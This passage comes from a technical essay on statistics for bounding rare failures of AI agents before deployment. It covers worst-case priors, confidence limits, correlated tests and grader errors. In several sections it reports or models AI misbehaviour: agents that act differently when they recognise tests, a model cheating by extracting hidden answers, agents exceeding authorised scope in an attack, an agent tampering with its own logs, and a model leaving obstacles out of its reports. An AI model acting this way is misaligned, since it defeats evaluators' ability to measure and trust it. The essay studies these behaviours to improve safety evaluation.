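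The error was small compared with the rest of the uncertainty. METR says that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the corrected values lie inside the published intervals. But the error was largest for the most capable models, which have the fewest informative tasks. Similarly, the prior matters most for an agent with only 20 runs.

Removing the prior may not be the best correction either. METR also tried pulling each model's slope towards the average of all the models, as a hierarchical model would. METR's predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as it pulled harder, and were best when every model had the same slope. With that shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of a little over 8 hours, compared with about 12 hours in the corrected fit without a prior.

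## Bounds that do not rest on a single prior

People who cannot agree on a prior for the file-handling agent may still agree on a weaker statement. Suppose the developer, the company and an outside sceptic agree only that there is at least an even chance that the agent never deletes the wrong files. Many priors fit this statement. One puts the other half of the probability on failure rates near 1 in a million, and another puts it on rates near 50%. Statisticians call such a collection of priors a credal set. The evaluator can update every prior in the set on the same 20 clean runs and report the worst resulting forecast.

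Engineers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and use it for software that must not fail, such as a nuclear plant's protection system. The assessor states a few probabilities that good evidence supports and leaves the rest of the prior open. Earlier researchers had solved special cases, and Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for the common question of how likely the software is to get through its next m uses without a failure.

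### Finding the worst prior

If the agent has failed k times in n runs, the chance of m clean uses under any one prior is a ratio of two averages over that prior:

E[θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / E[θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The denominator is the average chance of the observed results, and the numerator is the average chance of those results followed by m clean uses. CBI looks for the prior that makes the ratio as small as possible while keeping to the stated probabilities:

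P(θ in range 1) = p₁, P(θ in range 2) = p₂, and so on

There are infinitely many priors to search, but Salako and Muhammad show that the worst one puts all the probability of each range on a single failure rate. The evaluator therefore has to find only one rate per range. When there have been no failures, these rates depend on a critical rate θ*. Ranges below θ* have their probability at their upper end, ranges above it have theirs at their lower end, and the range that contains θ* has its probability at θ* itself. The worst-case chance of m clean uses is then

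(1 − θ*)ᵐ × (n + m)/n

and only one θ* makes this equal to the ratio above.

For the agent, the parties grant a probability p that the failure rate is exactly zero. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − p on a single rate x. With p = 0.5, 20 clean runs and 100 future uses, the chance of no deletions is

[0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)¹²⁰] / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)²⁰]

The table shows what happens as x increases.

| Rate x, if the agent can fail | Chance of 20 clean runs at that rate | Posterior probability that the agent never fails | Chance of at least one deletion in 100 uses |
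|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 50% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 29% |
| 2.2% | 64% | 61% | 35% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% | 26% |
| 10% | 12% | 89% | 11% |

An agent with a very low failure rate would probably get through 100 uses without a deletion. The clean runs are strong evidence against a high rate, so a prior that puts weight on one barely lowers the predicted chance of no deletions. The worst rate lies in between. Writing u for (1 − x)²⁰ and setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives 6u⁵ + 5u⁶ = 1. The solution is u = 0.6415, so x is 2.2%. The chance of no deletions is then (1 + 0.0697)/(1 + 0.6415), or 65.2%, and the worst-case chance of at least one is about 35%.

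If the parties grant only a 10% chance that the agent never fails, the same steps give u = 0.510 and x = 3.3%. The chance of no deletions is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0176)/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.510), or about 21%, so the worst-case chance of at least one deletion is about 79%. If they granted a 90% chance that the agent never fails, the worst-case chance would fall to 6%.

The uniform prior gave 83% for the same 20 runs and 100 uses, so a method called "conservative" can forecast a much lower risk than the uniform prior does. The uniform prior is not in either credal set because it gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. The 35% is low mostly because it assumes an even chance that the agent never fails, which is a large concession. Without any assumed chance that the agent never fails, the worst case is a 100% chance of a deletion, however many runs were clean.

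Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that a language model picks its words at random, so the probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. This hardly matters for 100 uses. If the parties grant only an even chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, rather than exactly zero, the worst case rises from 34.8% to 35.5%.

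Nobody believes that the agent's failure rate is either zero or exactly 2.2%. Salako and Muhammad accept this. They say the worst prior represents a cautious reading of the evidence, while the stated probabilities represent the assessor's beliefs.

### The price of leaving the prior open

Salako and Muhammad compare how much testing a claim needs under a full prior and under partial versions of it. They return to Littlewood and Wright's reactor software, this time with the claim that it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. For the partial versions, they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: up to 1 in a million, between that and a second cut-off, and above the second cut-off.

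| Prior | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full uniform prior | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| Partial, second cut-off at 1 in 10,000 | 46,861 | 52,320 |
| Partial, second cut-off at 1 in 50,000 | 39,294 | 59,357 |
| Partial, second cut-off at 1 in 100,000 | 40,440 | 62,567 |

The partial versions all give the three ranges the same probabilities as the uniform prior does. They need 8 to 10 times as much testing because they don't specify how the probability is spread within each range. For an AI agent at $18 a run, this raises the cost from about $83,000 to at least $700,000. An assessor who can defend more cut-offs needs fewer tests, because the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the ranges get narrower.

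When the tests produce no failures, the requirement falls and then rises as the second cut-off moves down. An evaluator could therefore try several cut-offs after the tests and pick a convenient one, so the cut-offs, like the prior, need to be fixed before testing.

### After a failure

If the agent deletes the wrong files even once in its 20 runs, the bound rises from 35% to 100%. The failure rules out an agent that never fails, and the parties have not agreed on how the other half of the prior probability is distributed. The worst prior can put all of that half on a failure rate close to 100%. That rate fits the 19 clean runs extremely badly, but it gets all the posterior probability because the prior leaves no other possible rate.

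Adding one more agreed fact does not always help. Suppose the parties also accept a 40% chance that the failure rate is above zero but no higher than 1%, which leaves 10% for higher rates. After 20 clean runs, the worst case improves from 35% to 30%. After one failure in 20, it is still 100%, because a prior in the set can put the 40% so close to zero that the failure practically rules out those rates along with zero itself. The bound becomes useful only when the parties also divide the lower range, for example into 20% for rates up to 0.1% and 20% for rates between 0.1% and 1%. A prior can then no longer put the second 20% arbitrarily close to zero, so the worst case falls to 91%.

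Even then, the worst-case chance of a deletion in 100 uses would never fall below 63%, however many clean runs followed that one failure, because the set contains a prior that puts all the probability the failure has not ruled out on a deletion rate of exactly 1% per use. In the reactor example, if the assessor's highest cut-off is above roughly 1 in 4,600, no number of clean tests after a single failure could support the claim about 46 demands.

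Salako and Muhammad consider it misguided to call such results too conservative, because a reliability of zero correctly reflects that the assessor's few stated beliefs cannot exclude a very bad system. That describes the calculation fairly, but a company with one failure in 20 runs still has no usable forecast. The company could ask the parties for more cut-offs, but by then everyone knows the test result and which cut-offs would help. It would be better to find the problem before testing, by calculating the bound that a single failure would produce.

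### The worst prior changes with the claim

Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. With 20 clean runs and an even chance that the agent never fails, the worst prior depends on how far ahead the company is looking.

| Claim about | Worst rate, if the agent can fail | Worst-case chance of at least one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The next use | 6% | 1.3% |
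| The next 100 uses | 2.2% | 34.8% |
| The next 10,000 uses | 0.07% | 49.6% |

The worst agent for a single use fails fairly often, while the worst agent for 10,000 uses fails rarely enough to almost always pass the tests but often enough to almost always fail at least once later. An evaluator who found the worst prior for the next use and kept it for 10,000 uses would report a worst case of 22%, less than half the real one.

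No single prior gives all three figures, so the company can't combine them into one forecast of how many backup slots it needs. CBI suits a decision with a fixed pass mark, such as "release only if the risk over 100 uses is at most 20%". To meet that standard, the agent would need 78 clean runs if the parties grant an even chance, about 440 if they grant only 10%, and 399 under the uniform prior.

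### The worst of the plausible profiles

An evaluator with a list of candidate profiles can look for the worst case among them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outvote the member who is right. If it instead uses the highest prediction of harm, it cannot underestimate the risk.

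Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to decide which ones to consult. The steps are as follows.

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Go down the list and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, with its own probability included.
3. Report the highest risk of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

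They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list no matter how much data comes in. If it stays on the list, the reported risk is never too low. The proof does not require independent observations.

For the careful, sloppy and reckless profiles, the posterior probabilities after 20 clean runs were 0.745, 0.254 and 0.001.

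| α | Profiles that remain | Reported chance of a deletion in 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Careful | 9.5% |
| Just under 0.005 | Careful, sloppy | 87% |
| 0.001 | All three | Almost 100% |

The reckless profile was the least likely before testing, with a prior of 0.1. For a 95% guarantee to hold whichever profile is true, α must therefore be below 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. The bound is then 87%, three times the 29% that averaging gives. The method still starts from one prior, but a small change to that prior matters only if it adds a profile to the list or removes one.

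Bengio and colleagues' simpler rule for independent data selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. It also picks the sloppy profile and 87%. But the rule is certain to be safe only after enough data, and the proof does not establish how much is enough, so it offers weak support to an evaluator with 20 runs.

Keeping a list also protects against some errors that testing cannot reveal. Suppose the agent can edit the log that records its deletions. One theory says the log shows every deletion, and another says it shows only what the agent leaves in it. Both predict the same records until the agent first tampers with them. Reporting only the more probable theory might discard the dangerous one, whereas a small enough α keeps both on the list. However, the list can also lead to excessive caution, because a theory that passes every test yet predicts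 disaster after release stays on it even if the agent is harmless. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

A small simulation tested the bounds. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward went above a threshold. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk was too high. Over 10,000 episodes, the cautious list with a small α prevented most explosions by blocking nearly every action, so the agent earned little reward. With a large α, it blocked few actions and the agent often caused explosions. With an intermediate α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories.

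That result favours averaging, but the simulation's setup gave averaging an advantage. Bengio and colleagues drew the true theory from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the prior was exactly right. The cautious bound is meant for cases where the prior may be wrong, and the simulation didn't include any.

### When the true profile is missing

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted online, argues that this condition cannot be checked separately from the original safety problem. To confirm that one of the system's theories describes the world well enough to predict harm, someone would have to establish that the system understands the world adequately, which was the original problem. The critique adds that Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly, and it treats the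 bound as a sound first step.

The cautious bound can be too low when the agent's true failure rate matches none of the three profiles. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong files in 5% of runs. It has a 36% chance of passing all 20 tests. If it passes, the bound on the chance of at least one such deletion in 100 uses is 87%, but the true chance is 99.4%. More tests wouldn't help, because the posterior would concentrate on the sloppy profile, the closest of the three, and the bound would stay at 87%.

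In an earlier version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues give a case in which the posterior never settles. The coin is fair, but the prior gives probability to only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. If the bias is 90%, two more heads than tails make the first theory 81 times as probable as the second, and two more tails than heads reverse this. The posterior keeps moving between the two wrong theories, often giving one of them a very high probability.

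CBI is less exposed to this problem because it considers every failure rate from 0 to 100%. It can still leave out the truth if the agent's failure rate isn't constant.

### Limits without a prior

A confidence limit avoids the prior by asking which failure rates would make the test results surprising. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of only 5%. For 20 clean runs this means solving

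(1 − θ)²⁰ = 0.05

which gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. This is the one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is higher, at 16.8%. With one failure in 20, the one-sided limit is 21.6%.

The 13.9% limit is close to the 13.3% limit from a uniform prior, below which 95% of the posterior lies. But for the 13.9% limit, 95% is how often the procedure is right over repeated tests, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 13.9%. If a developer made only agents with a failure rate of 15%, about 4% of them would pass all 20 tests, and the limit would be wrong for every agent that did. Giving a probability for one agent's failure rate requires a prior, which is a view of what agents are like before testing.

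The company can use confidence limits to decide how many tests to run, although, like any interval, they are not a forecast. To be 95% confident that the risk over 100 uses is at most 20%, it would need 1,343 clean runs. With a uniform prior, it would need only 399 for a forecast of 20%, but this is an easier standard because only the average risk has to be at most 20%.

Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They object that the lower limit stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, which may take a very large number of samples when the harm is rare. In their example, a model gave no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher setting, where the limits jumped with each harmful answer.

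They therefore calculate a lower bound differently, using a program that searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the product of these is the probability of a complete answer. If the program found three harmful answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the model's chance of answering that prompt harmfully would be at least 3.5 in a million. The search uses the model's internal activations to guess where harmful answers are likely. A bad guess can lower the bound but can't make it false. The method can establish a minimum level of danger, but not that a model is safe. It needs no prior or confidence level, but it does need a reliable judge of what counts as harmful.

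### Choosing an interval for a small sample

Many evaluations still use the normal approximation, which extends a 95% interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed failure rate. With 0 failures in 20 runs, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were known exactly. With 1 failure in 20, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative. If the true failure rate is 5%, these intervals contain it in only 64% of 20-run tests.

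Bowyer and colleagues reject the approximation for small samples because it makes error bars far too short. They recommend Bayesian intervals or better conventional ones, both of which are easy to calculate.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, checked many such methods by simulation and built the best performers into evalstats, a free Python package. For pass-or-fail results, the two best methods were the Bayesian interval with a Jeffreys prior and the Wilson interval, a conventional method that corrects the normal approximation by using the standard error implied by each candidate rate instead of the observed share. For 0 in 20, Wilson's upper limit is 16.1%. Arawjo made Wilson the default because he wanted to keep the package conventional, so the choice is not evidence against the Bayesian interval.

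Arawjo says that Bayesian methods offer more principled inference from small samples, can use earlier knowledge, and give the kind of probability that people wrongly read into confidence intervals. The package uses a Bayesian method to compare two systems on rating scales. His objections to Bayesian methods are that priors are hard for users to set up, some Bayesian intervals came out too wide, many of the methods need heavy computation, and many readers expect conventional statistics. He also criticises the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for comparing two models on the same questions. That method gets worse beyond about 125 questions, and a conventional method had better worst-case accuracy and ran much faster. This criticism concerns comparisons between models and does not affect a Bayesian interval for one agent's failure rate.

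Accurate intervals can be too wide to support a conclusion. In one of Arawjo's examples, a student compares eight prompts on 20 items. The percentile bootstrap, a popular resampling method, gives intervals that contain the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time instead of 95%. The intervals in evalstats are reliable, but they single out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples with 20 items, compared with 97% with 80 items.

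Arawjo's single-system pass-or-fail simulations used pass rates between 2% and 98%, so they don't show how the intervals behave in a safety test where an agent fails once in 1,000 runs. He also judged each method by how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated samples, which is the standard that confidence intervals are designed to meet.

### Poor data that make a risk look small

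The strongest argument for that standard comes from spaceflight. When a satellite is about to pass close to another object, analysts calculate the probability of a collision from uncertain tracking data. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) examine how poorer data can lower the computed probability.

Suppose the two objects collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other, and the distance estimated from tracking data is 100 metres. If the standard error of the tracking is 70 metres in each direction across the plane where they meet, the collision probability is about 0.37%. If the standard error is 1,000 metres, the probability drops to about 0.005%. It drops even though the analyst knows less, because the probability is spread over a much larger area, and only a tiny part of that area means a collision.

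With a tracking error of 1,000 metres, the computed probability of a collision would be only 1 in 20,000 even if the data pointed to a direct hit. An operator who moves a satellite only when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 would therefore never move this one, even when it was about to be hit.

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem affects any method that expresses uncertainty about a continuous quantity as an ordinary probability distribution, as a Bayesian posterior does. For any true value, there is some false statement to which the method will nearly always give a high probability. One example is the statement that the true value lies outside a tiny region drawn around it. Balch and colleagues recommend that operators draw a confidence region around each object's position and act when the regions overlap, which caps the rate of undetected collisions at a chosen level.

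Published replies have narrowed the problem but have not disproved the theorem. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An Exposition of the False Confidence Theorem*, found in worked examples that the extreme cases tend to arise when an analyst reduces several unknown quantities to one non-linear function of them, such as when two coordinates are reduced to a distance. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in Confidence Distributions!*, argue that the satellite problem can be avoided by building a distribution directly for the distance, so that its intervals have the right confidence levels. A Bayesian can also correctly answer that the low probability is right on average if close passes are distributed as the prior assumes, but this makes the operator's safety depend on the prior again.

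For the agent's single failure rate, the risk of false confidence depends mostly on the prior. Under a uniform prior, fewer clean runs always give a higher forecast of failure, and the Bayesian upper bound nearly matches the confidence limit. Under the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, 20 clean runs give an 88% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent with a true rate of 2% has a 67% chance of passing all 20 tests, and the evaluator would then be 88% sure that its rate is below 1%.

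With 20 harms and independent uniform priors, the evaluator can instead be falsely confident that some failure rate is high. If every true rate is 0.1%, even a perfect record of 20 runs per harm leaves the evaluator almost certain that at least one rate is above 1%. The highest of 20 rates is the kind of function that Carmichael and Williams warn about. An evaluator can find such cases before testing by simulating agents with known failure rates and counting how often the planned report would assign high probability to a false claim.

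## When the tests do not represent real use

The forecasts and the cautious bounds for the file-handling agent both depend on the test runs being a fair sample of real use. The evaluator assumes that the runs are independent, that the failure rate will be the same at the company as in testing, and that the record of which runs failed is correct. Reporting the full posterior instead of the most probable value removes none of these assumptions. If the test folders were tidier than the company's, the posterior describes the failure rate on tidy folders. Another 2,000 runs on such folders would make the posterior very narrow without showing how often the agent fails on the company's folders.

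The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem in a test of hacking ability. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. But a setup error had given both models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended. With a uniform prior, 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% probability that the success rate is above 79%. That figure applies to an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. More runs would not have exposed the error, because it affected every run.

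Even a correctly run evaluation can mislead if its mix of tasks differs from real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research work without help. They succeed in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. On a test with eight monitoring tasks and one of each other kind, the agents would score 69%. For a team with two monitoring tasks and four of each other kind, their success rate would be 40%. An agent's rate of wrong deletions could vary just as much between tasks. If an evaluator publishes results for each kind of task, a company can reweight them to match its own work.

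### Near-duplicate tests

Suppose the evaluator built only four folders and worded the request five ways in each. Like repeated runs of one task, these 20 runs carry less information than runs in 20 different folders. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would estimate the average failure rate equally well:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number per folder, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same folder, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With ρ = 0.5, the 20 runs count as 20/3, or about 7, independent runs. With that number, the uniform-prior forecast gives a 93% chance of a wrong deletion in 100 uses, up from 83%. Extra wordings would hardly help, because four folders with this correlation can't count for more than 4/0.5, or 8, independent runs.

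The formula gives the exact variance of an average but only roughly indicates how much evidence a clean record provides. If failure rates vary between folders according to a Beta(0.05, 0.95) distribution, the average rate is 5% and ρ is 0.5. The agent then has a 63% chance of passing all 20 runs, which is the same as its chance of passing about 9 independent runs with a 5% failure rate. The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean record because all the results are the same, so the value has to come from earlier agents or from judgement.

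Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ask what happens when an assessor is not sure that the tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that another failure follows a failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If a failure is always followed by another, every test has the same result as the first, so a system that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing any number of tests.

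In the main example, an assessor wants confidence that a nuclear protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and gives a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated. Under conservative Bayesian inference, confidence at first grows almost as fast as it would with independent tests. It then peaks and falls toward zero, even though no test has failed.

A simplified example with the file-handling agent shows why. Before testing, an evaluator assigns a 90% probability that the agent's failure rate is 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 5%. A sceptic agrees, but assigns half of that 10% to an agent with a 5% failure rate whose tests either all pass or all fail.

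| Clean runs | Probability that the rate is 0.1%, if the tests are certainly independent | The same, with the sceptic's 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 96% | 93% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 72% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 11% |

An agent that fails in 0.1% of runs has less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 independent runs without a failure. A perfect record is much more likely if the tests were ones the agent was always going to pass. One isolated failure would rule out that possibility and restore the sceptic's confidence in the lower rate to almost 100%. In a follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao likewise find that a record with some failures can sometimes inspire more confidence than a perfect one.

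The sceptic in this example has only a small doubt, but it concerns total dependence between runs. Mild dependence weakens the evidence much less. If the chance of another failure after a failure were only 10%, 20 clean runs would still count as about 18 independent ones when failures are rare. The fall in confidence also depends on a prior that rules out a perfect system. Preliminary results by Salako and Zhao suggest that the two analyses agree much better when the assessor gives some probability to a failure rate of zero.

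In the table, this kind of doubt makes a difference of only about three percentage points for an evaluator with 20 runs. It matters much more to a developer who wants to support a very strong claim with thousands of clean runs. Salako and Zhao name two ordinary causes of such clean records: tests that are too easy and a checker that misses failures.

### Two profiles that pass the same tests

The careful, sloppy and reckless agents behave differently in tests, so enough testing will tell them apart. Testing cannot distinguish agents that differ only in real use. For example, a steady agent might delete the wrong files in 0.1% of both tests and real uses, while a split agent does so in 0.1% of tests but 10% of real uses.

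Any number of clean tests leaves the odds between these two profiles unchanged, as with the harmless and the scheming agent. A steady agent has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong deletion in 100 uses, while a split agent is almost certain to make one. An evaluator who gives the split profile a prior of 5% therefore forecasts

0.95 × 9.5% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 14%

| Prior for the split profile | Chance of a deletion in 100 uses, from the most probable profile | The same, averaging over both | Expected deletions, averaging over both |
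|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 9.5% | 37% | 3.1 |

The most probable profile leaves out the split agent, so it gives a 9.5% chance of at least one deletion and an expected 0.1 deletions whether the evaluator thinks a split agent is very unlikely or nearly as likely as not. The predictive distribution includes the split agent, with a weight determined by the prior.

As with any disputed prior, the evaluator can report the forecast under both 5% and 30%. More tests of the same kind would not bring the two forecasts closer together, and the company should know this before paying for them.

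### Models that recognise tests

An agent can behave differently in tests only if the tests differ from real use in some way. A difference such as tidier folders could change its behavior even if it does not detect that it is being tested. Many language models, however, can distinguish tests from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 records of conversations and agent runs to 12 models. Of these records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where a record came from and combined the answers into a score. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models got between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI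 and Google did better than its predecessors.

The trend seems to continue in later models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for those models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests. They also review studies in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change, so awareness can matter. A model might behave well because it expects somebody to check, or badly because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. If it behaves badly for that reason, the tests would overstate the risk.

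For the evaluator, awareness changes the likelihood. Suppose a split agent recognises a share r of the tests, and behaves in the others as it would in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then

r × 0.1% + (1 − r) × 10%

The table starts from a 30% prior for the split profile and shows the position after 200 clean runs.

| Share of tests recognised | Split agent's failure rate in tests | Probability of the split profile | Chance of a deletion in the next 100 uses |
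|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 30% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14% | 22% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 10% |

Tests can be useful even if the agent recognises most of them. If it mistakes one test in five for real use, 200 clean runs nearly rule out the split profile. This calculation assumes that each test has an independent chance of going unrecognised. If the agent recognises every test built from the same template, another hundred from that template add no evidence against the split profile.

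An evaluator can't take r, the share of tests a model recognises while working, directly from a benchmark like *EvalDetectBench*. A score of 0.89 on that benchmark measures how well a model ranks pairs of records. The scores also depend on which real conversations the researchers use for comparison. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in the judgements.

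### Deciding what counts as a failure

Someone also has to label each run, and an agent can behave in ways that fit none of the labels. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon three times, counting the cheating runs differently each time.

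| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the accidental prior in METR's code had changed recent time horizons by up to 20%. In a separate note on the limits of the measure, METR says different conventions for timing the human testers could change the result by a factor of more than 1.25. The interval for the standard method excludes both of the other estimates because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has decided how to count cheating.

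METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on additional benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a measured cheating rate depends partly on the test.

The same choice comes up in safety tests. Suppose the file-handling agent deletes nothing it shouldn't in 20 runs, but in three of them it finds the evaluator's list of protected files and works from that. With a uniform prior, the expected number of deletions in the next 100 uses is 4.5 if the three runs count as clean, 5.3 if they are left out, and 18 if they count as failures. For a forecast of lost files, leaving them out makes the most sense, since the company's folders come with no such list. But searching for the evaluator's answers is also unwanted behaviour, and it should have its own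 entry in the safety profile.

### Errors by automated graders

A language model that grades the runs can miss failures and raise false alarms. If it catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of clean runs, the share of runs it flags will be

sθ + f(1 − θ)

The evaluator can replace θ in the likelihood with this expression. If the grader never raises a false alarm but catches only 70% of wrong deletions, 20 unflagged runs provide about as much evidence as 14 correctly graded ones. The chance of at least one wrong deletion in 100 uses then rises from 83% to 87%.

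False alarms cause more trouble when failures are rare. Say the grader flags 20 of 2,000 runs. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, false alarms alone can explain all 20 flags, and the best estimate of the failure rate is zero. If its false-alarm rate is 0.5% and it catches 90% of real failures, the estimate is about 0.6%, which means a 43% chance of at least one deletion in 100 uses. Running more tests with the same grader won't show which false-alarm rate is right, so the evaluator needs people to check some of the flagged runs.

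People should also check a sample of unflagged runs, but when failures are rare, the sample may contain none. The evaluator can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader finds. If the grader finds all 20 planted failures, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that s is above 87%. The evaluator should then average the forecast over the possible values of s and f instead of plugging in one value for each. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than the agent's own.

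A test of rare failures must itself contain very few errors, as METR's note shows. To measure what a model can do with 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with a labelling error rate far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate that the model could do no task with 99% reliability.

Graders are probably weakest on harms that take judgement to recognise. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. A grader can also go wrong by trusting the agent's account of its own work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The grader can easily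 check for wrong deletions by comparing the folder before and after the run.

### Narrowing the gap between test and use

After 20 clean runs, an evaluator will often learn more from a different kind of test than from repeating the old one. AISI plans to run the next version of its network simulation from starting positions both outside and inside the network, which will show how much the foothold contributed. The evaluator of the file-handling agent could add badly labelled archives, longer sessions, and copies of real company folders.

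Incidents in use can show which tests are missing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The 48% shows that the test can detect the problem in at least one model. How far we can trust the 0% depends on the number of runs and on whether Astra behaved as it would in real use.

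Evidence from real use can separate profiles that tests cannot. Suppose the company lets the agent work on real folders for a while but keeps a full backup so it can undo any deletion. A steady agent has a 98% chance of getting through 20 real uses without a wrong deletion, while a split agent has only a 12% chance. Twenty clean uses would cut the probability of the split profile from 30% to 5%, and the chance of a wrong deletion in the next 100 uses from 37% to 14%. This works only if the agent behaves the same under supervision as it will afterwards, and if somebody notices any missing files. It also suits only harms that the company can reverse, which rules out harms such as leaking a password.

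The evaluator can also put the remaining gap into the calculation. One way is to multiply the failure rate in tests by an unknown factor G. Take the agent with 2,000 clean runs, whose chance of a wrong deletion in 100 uses was 4.8%, and suppose the evaluator gives G a 50% chance of being 1, a 30% chance of being 3 and a 20% chance of being 10. The forecast becomes

0.5 × 4.8% + 0.3 × 13% + 0.2 × 33% ≈ 13%

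A multiplier implies that enough clean tests can bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes, because ten times a tiny rate is still tiny. This isn't true of the split agent, so the evaluator needs to add a failure rate that applies only in use and doesn't shrink as tests accumulate. If there is a 10% chance that this extra rate is 10% per use, the forecast risk of failure over 100 uses never falls below about 10%, however many tests the agent passes.

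Both versions need another prior, and experts may dispute it as much as they dispute the prior for the failure rate. But a developer with several earlier models can compare each one's failure rates in testing with its rates after release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, and base the distribution of G on those comparisons. The estimate may be too low for a new model that recognises more tests than its predecessors.

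## Which report predicts later results better

A developer with records of earlier models' tests and later behavior can check which report predicts better. For each model, an evaluator makes both predictions from only the first 20 runs, then compares them with what the model did next.

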